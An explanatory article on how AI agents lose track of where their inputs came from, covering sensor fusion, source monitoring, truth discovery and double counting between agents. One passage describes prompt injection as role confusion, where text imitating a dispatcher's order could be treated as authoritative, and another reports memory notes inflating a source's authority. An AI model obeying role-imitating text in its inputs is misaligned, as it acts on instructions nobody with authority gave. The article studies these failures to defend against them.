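# AI agents that combine many sources: what is lost when the origin of their inputs is not kept

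## What does it mean for an agent to lose the origin of its inputs?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that takes in information about the world and uses it to choose its actions. Most agents draw on several sources. A delivery robot has cameras and wheel sensors, while an assistant built on a language model (a program trained to continue text) has web pages, its user's messages and the output of other software. The agent combines these inputs, a step engineers call fusion, into an internal picture of the world. It often keeps that picture after losing any record of where each part came from. Sometimes this does no harm. In other cases the agent ends up wrong, or far more confident than its evidence justifies, and the people who have to check it cannot trace its conclusions back to their sources.

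Here, a report is one item of input about the state of the world, such as a sensor reading, a news article or a text message. Its source is the sensor, person, document or program that issued it. The world model is the agent's internal picture of the world, which it uses to predict and act, and it can be anything from a page of notes to a single number. Provenance is the record of where an item came from and how it was produced. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, includes in provenance the source, a timestamp and the chain of transformations behind the item.

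Lineage is the part of provenance that names the earlier items an item came from. Tracing it back far enough leads to the evidence root, which is the original observation, such as somebody looking at the river or the float rising in a gauge. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the provenance vocabulary of the web-standards body W3C, separates derivation from support. A record of derivation shows what an item came from, but not whether the transformation was correct or whether the earlier item gives any reason to believe the later one. For instance, a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything.

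### A bridge in a flood

An agent might route ambulances in a town where the river has flooded. The quickest way to the hospital crosses one bridge, and the agent must judge whether that bridge is closed. If it wrongly assumes the bridge is open, an ambulance has to turn back at a barrier. The opposite mistake sends every patient from the far bank on a long, unnecessary detour.

The agent has a camera on the bridge with rain on its lens, a river gauge upstream, and text messages from drivers. It also has three news articles reporting that the bridge is closed, all copies of one news-agency story, and a summary by a second agent that makes the same claim without giving any grounds for it.

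The three articles are an ordinary case. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) used a detector for near-identical text on a random sample of 200,000 English news articles, published by 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019. The detector linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of wire services, shared ownership or syndication. It finds only text that looks alike, so it can miss an article that retells an agency's story in new words. It also can't show which text was derived from which. If two newsrooms condense the same press release and another outlet copies one of the results, the detector puts all three texts in a single cluster.

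### What provenance carries

Provenance carries three separate facts, and an agent can keep one of them while losing the others.

One thing the agent loses is the reliability of the source, meaning the probability that its report is correct or the typical size of its error. A gauge that errs by two centimetres deserves more weight than one that errs by forty. A driver who has stood at the barrier is a more reliable source on whether a road is closed than a driver who only heard about it. An agent that has only the word "closed", and does not know who reported it, cannot work out how much to change its estimate.

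Provenance also shows whether two reports share a source, which matters because such reports tend to be wrong together. If the agency's correspondent mistook a closed lane for a closed bridge, all three articles repeat the mistake, and an agent that counts them as three independent reports will be too confident. The second agent's summary is harder to weigh because it may rest on a phone call to the police or on the same agency story, and its wording would be identical either way.

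The origin of an input also determines its source authority, which is what the source may make the agent believe or do. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar program, which can establish that a time slot is free but not that the user wants to book it. Similarly, the sentence "The user lives in Seattle" could justify a change to the user's profile if it came from the user, but not if it came from a third party whom the user never endorsed, even if it is true. In the flood example, a news article may be accurate about the bridge and still have no authority to send ambulances to the northern crossing. The duty dispatcher has that authority even on a day when she is mistaken about the river.

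Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to authority. Ding and colleagues treat authority and provenance as separate properties of a stored item, but note that provenance often supplies the evidence for authority. Of the six properties they looked for, authority had received the least attention, with 72 of the 435 works in their survey dealing with it.

### One message in four places

At 14:05 a driver writes, "A guy at the depot says the bridge is probably shut." The message is second-hand and hedged. The man at the depot may have read the agency story on his phone, and neither he nor the driver has the authority to close a route. Where the message goes next determines how much of this context is kept.

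The first case is a numerical state estimate, the form in which many robots and tracking systems hold their world model. Suppose the agent puts the probability of closure at 0.60 before the message arrives, and treats a message of this kind as twice as likely when the bridge is closed as when it is open. The message raises the odds of closure from 1.5 to 3, and the probability from 0.60 to 0.75. The agent keeps the 0.75 but not the driver, the depot or the hour. The driver's reliability affected how far the number moved, but nobody can recover it from the result, because an agent that started at 0.50 and received a report three times as likely under closure would also hold 0.75. The number also doesn't record authority or show whether the earlier 0.60 already included the agency story, in which case the message may have added nothing.

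A language model, by contrast, reads one continuous stream of text, in which the surrounding software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, web pages and the output of other programs, with markers that give the role of each part. The driver's message keeps all its words here, including "probably" and the depot, and has a marker in front of it, but the marker can fail to have its effect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measures how models internally identify who is speaking. The researchers wrapped identical passages in each of five role markers and built probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal state. Because only the markers differed, the probes could learn nothing else. The researchers found that when marker and writing style conflict, style dominates, and text that imitates a more privileged role takes on that role inside the model.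 If the driver had written "All units divert to the northern crossing, effective immediately", the model might well have treated him as the dispatcher.

Agents that run for days cannot keep their whole history in view, so many of them periodically rewrite it as short, lasting notes, a step known as consolidation. The driver's message becomes the note "The bridge is closed", which keeps the claim but drops the driver, the depot and the "probably". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) points out that the agent then cannot re-derive the conclusion or correct it. Zhan and colleagues tried seven consolidation procedures with each of seven language models, and in 48 of the 49 combinations some notes implied more authority than their source had. (The exception kept none of the unauthorised claims.) The cause can also be ordinary code rather than a language model. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*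 (2026), which reports on deploying such a memory, describes a merging step that rebuilt each note's attached data from a fixed list of fields. It silently discarded any provenance not on the list, including the number of items that supported the note.

Finally, the developer might train the next version of the model on the season's logs. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, for each piece of text. The message leaves at most a slight tendency to associate this bridge with closure. No particular weight corresponds to the driver, and the weights have no field for storing his name.

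Trained weights can also obscure the origin of an answer when the model is given the source. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) concerns systems that fetch a document and give it to the model with the question. When the document overlaps with the training data, the model may answer from its training instead. An agent given this morning's bulletin on the bridge could repeat last year's answer from its training, and if the bulletin agreed with that answer, an operator could not tell which source the agent had used.

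### The comparison with human memory

People lose sources too, and psychologists call the process of working them out source monitoring. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out the framework on which later research builds. In that framework, people infer a memory's origin from its features, because the memory has no tag that states it. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story with sounds but no pictures, and so attributes it to the radio rather than television. Place, time, emotion and traces of one's own thinking are also clues. According to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, imagined events typically leave fewer perceptual details and more traces of thinking than real ones.

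People also guess the source of a statement from its content. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a person who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such guesses are reliable only when sources say what people expect of them. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that researchers widely regard remembering a source as harder than remembering the item itself.

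Source amnesia is knowing a fact without being able to recall where, when or how one learned it. Everybody has a mild form of it. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* describes a severe case, a man the researchers call CJ, who has had amnesia since childhood. They taught him new abbreviations, and when they asked where he had learned them, he named plausible settings that changed from session to session. Five years later, he credited half of the abbreviations to a researcher who had never attended the training.

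Engineers have borrowed directly from this literature. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that agents that store their history as plain text make source-monitoring errors, and they propose a memory in which every claim must keep a link to the verbatim passage that supports it. Human memory has no such link, but software can label a report when it arrives and keep the label intact for years. When an agent loses a source, it is often because somebody built a step that dropped it, and such a step can remove the sources of every item in the store on the same day.

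An agent also has different clues to the origin of its inputs than a person does. A person's memory of a voice on the radio includes its sound. If other software has already turned the camera's picture into a caption, the caption, the driver's message and the article all reach the language model as words, with no sensory detail to tell them apart. The model can still use style as a clue, although anyone can imitate a style.

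Like people, language models may sometimes have to infer where information came from rather than look it up. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) reports a test of six models, adapted from one for people. The models worked through word pairs in which either the experimenters supplied the second word or the model invented it, and then had to judge which had happened. When asked straight after each pair, with the word still in front of them, the models recognised their own inventions every time. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied ones, where guessing would get 50%. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families, which are well behind the current frontier, so the percentages may not carry over to newer systems.

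Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines whether a model says it answered from a document or from its own knowledge. Four models read a one-sentence document, such as a false statement that the capital of France is Tokyo, and answered a question. The researchers then removed the document from the model's cache (the working state it keeps while processing a conversation) or replaced it with another. The model's account of its source never changed. Next they copied in the cached state of the question and answer from another run, where the wording was the same but the document was different, and the account followed the copied state every time. The account therefore depends on a trace left by answering, not on rereading the document. This seems to me closer to human source monitoring than to a database lookup.

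## When can an agent discard the source of a report without losing accuracy?

In one common case, an agent can discard its sources without losing accuracy. Suppose several gauges measure the height of a river at the same moment, and each reading is the true height plus a random error. The errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, and the agent knows how large each gauge's errors tend to be. Once the agent has combined the readings correctly, it can delete them and the names of the gauges without changing its later estimates.

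### Combining gauge readings

Let $\mu$ be the true height, $x_i$ the reading of gauge $i$, and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of that gauge's error, which is its typical size. If the height is $\mu$, the probability density of the reading $x_i$ is proportional to $\exp(-(x_i-\mu)^2/2\sigma_i^2)$. The errors are independent, so the agent multiplies these terms together, which amounts to adding their exponents. Collecting everything that contains $\mu$ gives

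$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\mu)^2}{\sigma_i^2} = -\frac{1}{2}\,\Lambda\,(\mu-m)^2 + \text{terms without } \mu, \qquad \Lambda=\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \quad m=\frac{1}{\Lambda}\sum_i \frac{x_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

The result is a single Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $1/\Lambda$, assuming the agent had no prior information about the height. A Gaussian prior would count as one more reading. Engineers call $1/\sigma_i^2$ the precision of a reading. Precisions add, and each reading is weighted in proportion to its precision. *A Bayesian Approach to Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (Weng and Djurić, 2013) gives a more general matrix formula that allows for correlated errors and reduces to this one when the correlations are zero.

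For example, one gauge with a typical error of 2 cm reads 310 cm, and another with a typical error of 4 cm reads 320 cm. The first gets four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 312 cm, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 cm. A plain average would give 315 cm with a standard deviation of about 2.2 cm, making it less accurate than the better gauge alone.

A third gauge, also with a typical error of 4 cm, then reads 318 cm. The agent gets 313 cm whether it combines all three original readings or uses the new one to update the fused estimate and its variance. Statisticians call a summary like this sufficient, because the original data add nothing to it.

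An agent can discard the source of a gauge reading without losing accuracy under three conditions. First, it must know the size of each gauge's error when it combines the readings, so it can forget which gauge sent a reading only after weighting it. Second, the errors must be independent. Weng and Djurić note that weighted averaging still works if the agent knows the correlation, but the agent must then know which readings are correlated, and reports with a shared origin usually arrive without that information. Third, nobody later revises their opinion of a source. If an engineer finds in June that the second gauge slipped on its post in March, the agent has to remove that gauge's readings from the total, but it can't tell from the total what they were.

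An agent that keeps only the fused numbers can also miss a faulty gauge. The first two gauges differed by 10 cm, which would happen only about one time in forty if their error sizes were right, so an engineer who saw both readings might suspect a fault. The agent loses this evidence when it drops the terms without $\mu$, which contain the disagreement. The fused standard deviation would be 1.8 cm even if the two gauges had agreed to the millimetre.

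Yes-or-no observations have a sufficient summary too. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a coin with an unknown bias. An observer who starts with no preference among the possible biases and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should give heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ on the next toss, and $k$ and $n$ can replace the whole sequence. The probability alone is not enough, because one head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5, but the next toss should move the first estimate much further.

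They then tested whether language models treat a record of tosses and a summary of its counts as equivalent. They measured how far new tosses moved a model's estimate and used this to calculate the weight it gave the old evidence, expressed as a number of tosses. For 64 old tosses, the correct weight is 64. Nine open-weight models gave the record a weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151, and the larger models came no closer to 64. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, they gave both forms a weight of 58 to 67. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Even when a summary is sufficient in theory, using it in place of the record can therefore change how an agent responds to new evidence.

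### Readings of unknown quality

If the agent doesn't know which gauges are accurate, one very noisy gauge can add a large error to a plain average, as *On Mean Estimation for Heteroscedastic Random Variables* (2020) points out. The median is more robust, but it gains little from a few very accurate readings.

Compton and Valiant (2023), in *Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances*, work out how much better an agent can do. In their setting, $m$ of $n$ independent readings have a typical error of at most 1, the others may have arbitrarily large errors, and the agent doesn't know which are which. Their algorithm relies on good readings clustering around the truth. It searches for a point with about as many readings just below it as just above, where a small shift in either direction would make the two counts unequal.

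No algorithm can do better in this setting, up to logarithmic factors, but the lack of labels still increases the error. With 10,000 readings of which 100 are good, the formula gives an error of about 0.22, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An agent that knew which 100 were good could average them and get an error of 0.1.

An agent can do without the identities of its sources if it knows which numbers came from the same source. When each source reports two quantities with the same error size for both, Compton and Valiant's method is nearly as accurate as is possible with known error sizes.

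### What the labels are worth

The accuracy lost by discarding sources is easiest to see when two sources disagree. Source A is right about whether a bridge is open or closed 90% of the time, and source B 60%. These rates are the same in both states, and the sources' errors are independent. Before any report, the agent considers the two states equally likely. A then reports that the bridge is closed, and B reports that it is open.

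If the bridge is closed, the probability of this pair of reports is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it is open, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The odds of closure are therefore 6 to 1, and the posterior (the probability after the evidence) is 6/7, or 0.857.

If the agent knows that it has one 90% source and one 60% source, but not which of them said "closed", it has to average over the two possibilities. The probability of getting these reports is then (0.36 + 0.06)/2 = 0.21 whether the bridge is closed or open, so the posterior stays at 0.5. Chen and Wang (2018), in *Anonymous Heterogeneous Distributed Detection*, prove that averaging over every possible assignment of reports to sensors is the best an agent can do here. Picking the single assignment that fits best, a common shortcut, does worse in general.

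| Reports | How often | Probability of "closed" with labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say closed | 29% | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Both say open | 29% | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| A says closed, B says open | 21% | 0.857 | 0.5 |
| A says open, B says closed | 21% | 0.143 | 0.5 |

Source labels make no difference when the sources agree. When the sources disagree, an agent without labels can only guess which one is right, so overall it is right 75% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent with labels.

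Information theory has a general measure of this loss, the conditional mutual information between the state of the world $S$ and the labels $L$, given the reports $R$:

$$I(S;L\mid R)=H(S\mid R)-H(S\mid R,L).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance between two possibilities and 0 for certainty. The formula takes the average uncertainty that remains after the agent has read the reports and subtracts what would remain if it also knew who sent them. For the bridge this is 0.63 − 0.46 = 0.17 bits. Source A's report alone removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, while both reports without labels remove only 0.37, so the agent would do better to discard B's report than to keep both without recording who sent them.

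The same quantity measures the loss in forecasting performance without labels. Under the logarithmic score, an agent that gave probability $q$ to the true outcome loses $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a confident mistake brings a large loss. *From Association to Decision Value* (2026), a paper on training data for robots, derives the expected loss as the entropy of the true conditional distribution plus a nonnegative penalty for stating any other probabilities. The best possible expected loss is therefore $H(S\mid R)$ without labels and $H(S\mid R,L)$ with them, and the difference is $I(S;L\mid R)$. In the bridge example, the agent without labels loses an extra 0.17 bits per pair of reports on average, however well it reasons.

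*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a good reason to choose this score, although the reason doesn't fully apply to the bridge. The paper requires that re-encoding the state without losing relevant information never increase the benefit of extra information. If the state has three or more possible values, the paper proves that conditional mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. With only two values, such as open and closed, many other measures meet it too. A dispatcher could reasonably count wrong calls instead, in which case the labels reduce errors from 25 in 100 to 10 in 100.

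An agent can discard the source of each report without losing accuracy if all the sources are equally reliable and make the same kinds of errors. As Chen and Wang note, a system with identical sensors needs only the number of sensors that reported each value. With mixed sensors, however, discarding the sources can make the reports useless. Suppose an electrician wires half the flood sensors on a road backwards, so that they are wrong 90% of the time, while the other half are right 90% of the time. About half of all the sensors will then report "flooded" whether the road is flooded or dry, so even ten thousand unlabelled reports won't help the agent tell which it is. If the reports were labelled, the agent could reverse those from the backward sensors.

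The loss is this complete only when some sources are wrong more often than they are right. If some sources were right 90% of the time and the rest 60%, the agent would still approach the truth as it received more reports, but more slowly.

All of this describes an ideal reasoner, but a language model may not use source labels well. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, evidence credited either to an authoritative source or to an anonymous one, such as an online post. The models stated more confidence when the credited source was authoritative, but their accuracy and calibration (how well stated confidence matches the actual success rate) did not always improve. Li, Wu and colleagues told newer models how often a source had been right. An ideal observer would discount an unreliable source from the start and drop its claim once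 new observations contradicted it. Of the six models the researchers ran locally, only Qwen3-32B did both.

### Learning which source to trust

So far the agent has known that one source is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but in practice it usually has to learn these rates. Suppose it finds out after each flood whether the bridge was really closed. If the reports are labeled with their source, the agent can count how often each source was right. For a source that was right in $k$ of $n$ cases, a reasonable estimate of its reliability is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, by the same rule as for the coin, so the agent needs to keep only $k$ and $n$ for each source.

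Without labels, the agent learns nothing from feedback on a disagreement, because it already knew that one report was right and the other wrong. If the errors are independent, it can work out the two reliabilities from the remaining cases. Both reports are right 54% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, and only reliabilities of 90% and 60% fit those figures. But swapping the two sources would produce the same history, so the agent can't learn which one is better from any amount of feedback. Even if somebody told it, it couldn't apply the answer, because the next reports would also arrive without labels.

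With labels, the agent can often estimate reliability even if nobody ever reveals the truth, because reliable sources tend to agree with each other. Add a source C that is right 80% of the time. Over a long history A and B agree on 58% of cases, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 56%. Write $a = 2r_A - 1$, where $r_A$ is A's reliability, and define $b$ and $c$ in the same way. For each pair, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate is the product of the two numbers, so $ab = 0.16$, $ac = 0.48$ and $bc = 0.12$. Then

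$$a^2=\frac{ab\cdot ac}{bc}=\frac{0.16\times 0.48}{0.12}=0.64,$$

which gives $a = 0.8$ and a reliability of 90%. The other square root, −0.8, would make A wrong 90% of the time. Agreement rates can't rule this out, because three sources with all their answers reversed would agree just as often. The agent has to assume that its sources are mostly right.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general method for medical records, where the patient's true state may be unknown. Each source gets a table, called a confusion matrix, that gives the probability of each answer for each true state. The table can describe a driver who often misses a closure but never reports a false one. As *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) explains, the procedure usually takes the majority vote as its first guess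 at the truth. It fills in each source's table from that guess, uses the tables to re-estimate the truth, and repeats these two steps until the results settle. The re-estimated probability of a state is proportional to the state's overall frequency multiplied by the probability, from each source's table, that the source would give its answer if that state were true.

*Crowdsourcing Without People* (2025) applies the model to clustering algorithms instead of human observers and states the model's assumptions. The true states occur with fixed frequencies, every source receives the same information, and the sources' answers are independent given the true state. Sources that copy one another violate the last assumption, and the method may wrongly count their agreement as evidence of reliability.

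Two sources are generally too few to estimate each one's reliability from how often they agree. An agreement rate of 58% fits reliabilities of 90% and 60%, but also two sources that are each right 70% of the time. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to labels from two language models, but it started from 400 human labels and built in a preference for correct answers.

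*BayesPath* (2026) also applies the method to an AI agent for pathology, in which an AI observer votes on what a tissue slide shows, once for each view of the slide. Without being given any correct answers, the method identified the observer's main errors, such as reading heart tissue as muscle. Because the votes come from the same observer, *BayesPath* scales them down so that all the votes on a slide together count as one.

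A related field, truth discovery, deals with conflicting claims in databases and on websites. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) defines the field's basic record as an object, a source and a value, so the source is part of the input. The methods give a source more weight if its claims are often true, and rate a claim as more likely to be true if highly weighted sources support it.

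In one illustration of truth discovery, three websites give the birthplaces of six politicians. The first and third list Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya, and the second lists it as Hawaii. Truth discovery picks Hawaii, but this result depends on how the method treats the first website. All three websites disagree about Gandhi. On the other five politicians, the second and third each agree with the majority four times, and the first does so twice. If the method only gives the first website half the weight of the others, it still picks Kenya. It picks Hawaii if it counts the first website's support against a claim, on the grounds that the website is wrong more often than right. Once Hawaii is accepted, the second website has the best record, so the method also accepts its answer for Gandhi.

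Most of these methods assume that a source is equally reliable on everything it reports. A driver might be right about roads but bad at judging the height of a river, so some methods estimate a separate reliability for each topic. Most also begin by giving every source the same weight, which works badly if most sources are unreliable. The survey cites one task in which 62% of the correct answers came from only one or two of 18 systems. A small set of verified answers helps, but the many sources that have made only one or two claims remain hard to rate.

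### The case for forgetting

Keeping every label has drawbacks. Ten gauges that each report once a second produce about 315 million readings a year, while the fused estimate of the river's height at any moment takes two numbers. Chen and Wang say that the overhead of identifying individual sensors rises sharply as a network grows. Most truth-discovery methods run on a complete dataset and have to start again when new data arrive, and Li, Gao and colleagues add that including poor sources can reduce accuracy. Storing the drivers' names also creates a privacy risk, because the memory could leak them.

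When an agent receives a very large number of readings, probably nobody will ever question most of them. If each source label takes a little storage and only one in a million ever matters, an engineer could sensibly drop them all, provided that the one mistake wouldn't do too much harm. But the agent has to decide whether to keep a label before it knows which source will turn out to be faulty.

An agent can sometimes discard a source's name without losing accuracy if it keeps the source's reliability or group. In the bridge example, knowing that the report came from the 90% source restores all of the lost accuracy, so the agent doesn't need A's name. The same is true in Chen and Wang's model, where the names of the sensors within a group make no difference once the agent knows the group. An agent could therefore store "driver at the barrier" or "second-hand message" and delete the driver's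 name. But it could not then learn that one particular driver always exaggerates, or remove his messages after he admits that he was never at the bridge.

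## Why do reports with a shared origin make an agent overconfident?

Combining independent reports makes an estimate more precise. An agent that has lost the origin of its reports often combines them as if they were all independent. If several reports come from one observation, the agent counts that observation several times. Its estimate may be no better than before, but the uncertainty it states shrinks with every repetition. Two agents can make each other overconfident in this way even if their messages are honest and their sensors work correctly.

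### A loop between two agents

Suppose agents A and B each measure the height of a river with their own gauge. Their errors are independent, and each has a variance of 4, or a typical error of 2 cm. A reads 310 cm and sends its estimate to B, which has read 316 cm. B correctly averages the two readings to get 313 cm, and adds their precisions, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, to get a variance of 2.

B then sends its result back to A. A still holds its own estimate of 310 cm and treats B's message as new evidence, so it adds 1/4 and 1/2 and reports a variance of 1.33. But A has counted its own reading twice, once directly and once through B. There is no third reading, so the correct variance is still 2. The double counting also pulls the estimate towards A's reading, from 313 cm to 312 cm. The actual variance of that estimate is 2.22, so A is now slightly less accurate than B even though it reports a lower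 variance.

If the agents keep exchanging messages, the gap widens. Each message adds the sender's claimed precision to the receiver's, so the claimed precision follows the Fibonacci numbers, equivalent to 2 readings, then 3, 5, 8 and 13. After ten messages, the agent that received the last one claims the precision of 144 readings and a typical error of 0.17 cm. Its real typical error is about 1.45 cm, and the two agents have still taken only two readings between them.

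Engineers call this double counting, rumour propagation or data incest. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as data circulating back to the agent that sent it, but it can also happen to an agent that never sent anything. If A sends its reading to B and C, and both pass their estimates on to D, then D receives A's reading twice. *Consensus-based joint target tracking and sensor localization* (Gao, Battistelli and colleagues, 2018) notes that one established message-passing method works well when the sensor network is a tree, with a single path between any two sensors, but double counts when the network contains cycles.

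### Dividing by the common information

There is an exact remedy. Let $Z_A$ be the data behind A's estimate of the state $x$, and $Z_B$ the data behind B's. The correct combination is

$$p(x\mid Z_A\cup Z_B)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid Z_A)\;p(x\mid Z_B)}{p(x\mid Z_A\cap Z_B)}.$$

Multiplying the two distributions counts the shared data twice, and dividing by the distribution based on that data removes one copy. This rule assumes that the data the agents don't share have independent errors. For Gaussians, dividing means subtracting precision. When A receives B's message, it should calculate 1/4 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/2, which gives the correct variance of 2 and estimate of 313 cm.

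To do this, A needs a record of what it shares with B, and B's message doesn't include one. The message contains only the estimate, 313 cm, and its variance, 2. B would have sent the same message if it had never heard from A and had combined readings of 312 cm and 314 cm from two gauges of its own. In that case, the agents would have no data in common, and A would be right to claim a variance of 1.33.

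With only two agents, the record can be small, because A just has to remember what it sent. In a tree-shaped network, one record per link is enough, because everything that two neighbours have learned from each other has passed over the link between them. If the network has loops, the same data can also arrive by another route, so an agent needs to know which observations lie behind each estimate it receives. Funk and colleagues say that tracking these observations can be cumbersome in large networks, and Liu, Liao and Ferrari (2020) say in *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning for Modeling Multiple Moving Targets* that it usually takes heavy computation.

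### How much can one observation support?

Sensor networks exchange numbers, but the problem is the same for text. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, analyses reports of any kind that descend from a common evidence root. Let $\Theta$ be the state of the world, $E$ the root, and $Y$ any collection of reports produced from $E$ alone. Then

$$I(\Theta;Y)\le I(\Theta;E),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is a standard result called the data-processing inequality. Newspapers can reprint, translate and summarise a correspondent's observation of the bridge, but all their articles together cannot contain more information about the bridge than the observation did.

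Bara uses the term "epistemic Sybil" for a report that adds nothing to those the agent already has. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many. The words "from $E$ alone" matter when a language model writes the report, because a model asked to paraphrase an article may correct it using what it learned in training. Its weights are then a second source of evidence.

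It doesn't follow that an agent should keep one report per root and throw away the rest. Suppose a camera photographs a river gauge, and several people each read the height from the photograph. The gauge's own error has variance $\sigma^2$ and is the same for everyone. Each person also makes an independent reading error with variance $\nu^2$. The average of $m$ readings therefore has a variance of $\sigma^2+\nu^2/m$, and its precision is the reciprocal of that:

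$$J_m=\frac{m}{m\sigma^2+\nu^2}.$$

Averaging more readings reduces the readers' errors but not the gauge's, so the precision levels off at $1/\sigma^2$. With both variances equal to 4, the figures are as follows.

| Readings of one photograph | Correct variance | Variance claimed if the agent assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 32 | 4.125 | 0.25 |

The claimed variances would be correct if each person had read a different gauge. The precision would then be $m/(\sigma^2+\nu^2)$, which grows without limit in proportion to the number of readings.

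When $m$ reports share a root, they carry as much information as $m/[1+\rho(m-1)]$ independent reports, where $\rho=\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\nu^2)$ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the root. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for people sampled from the same household or village. For the photograph, $\rho$ is 0.5, so 32 readings are equivalent to 1.94 independent ones, and no number of readings is equivalent to more than two. Bara simulated reports with equal root and reading variances and an agent that assumed the reports were independent. The agent's 95% intervals contained the truth 94.9% of the time with one report and 38.1% of the time with 32.

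### What two agreeing reports are worth

An agent could apply these corrections if it knew which reports shared an origin. Bara proves that, in general, it can't determine this from the reports alone.

Take two reports that the bridge is closed, each from a source that is right 70% of the time, and suppose the agent considered closure as likely as not beforehand. If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the probability of closure is 0.700. If the two are independent, the probability is

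$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 0.845.$$

The agent sees the same two reports whether they are independent or share an origin. A fixed rule gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. The agent can minimize its worst-case error by answering halfway between the two correct values, at about 0.772, which is off by 0.072 in either case. Choosing the answer at random doesn't reduce this error on average. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the sources' true reliability, which it would often have to guess.

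An agent that treats copies of one report as independent becomes more overconfident as the number of copies grows. Three independent reports would justify a probability of 0.927 and ten would justify 0.9998, but any number of copies justifies only 0.700. If the agent treats the three copied articles about the bridge as independent, it expects to be wrong 7% of the time but is wrong 30% of the time.

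The theorem rules out being right in each case, but an agent that knows how common copying is can still be right on average. Suppose half of all such pairs are copies. Copies always agree, while independent reports of this quality agree only 58% of the time, so when two reports agree, the probability that one is a copy rises from 50% to 63%. Weighting the answers for copied and independent pairs accordingly gives a probability of closure of 0.753. Over many agreeing pairs this figure would be well calibrated, although it would be too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one. If the agent misjudges how common copying is, its figure will not be calibrated either.

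### An experiment with language-model agents

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model in the class of Anthropic's Haiku. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo stated the revenue of one part of the business directly, that of a second as a percentage of the first, and that of a third as growth over the previous quarter, and the model had to work out the total. The memo served as the evidence root. True revenues averaged about 500, and the total implied by a memo differed from the true figure by a random error with a standard deviation of 50. The model could not know the revenues from training because the companies were invented. When it saw only a company's name, its guesses were far worse than guessing the average.

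A formula then combined the model's reports into an estimate with a 95% interval. The naive version of the formula treated every report as independent. With one report from one memo, its intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports from the same memo, this coverage fell to 26.3%, and the typical error was 5.5 times the standard deviation the formula calculated. A second version used the shared-root precision $J_m$, and its coverage stayed between 85% and 94%. Whether language models make the same mistake when they combine the reports themselves is a separate question.

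To check whether the number of reports was itself the problem, Bara held it at 16 and varied the number of memos about each company. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the naive intervals had 40.0% coverage and the intervals based on known roots had 86.0%. Both had 92.7% coverage when every report came from a different memo, because the naive formula's assumption was then correct.

The version given the roots still fell short of 95% because it assumed that reading errors were independent across reports, when errors by the same model on the same memo were strongly correlated. If they had been independent, the variance of the average report's error would have fallen from 7,627 with one report to 2,678 with 32. It actually fell from 9,177 to 7,510. On the 100 companies set aside for calibration, Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors at 0.719. If $\gamma$ is this correlation,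 the ceiling on precision falls from $1/\sigma^2$ to $1/(\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2)$. With the estimated variances, 32 reports were worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of readings by this model would bring the typical error below about 79, although the memo's own typical error was only 50.

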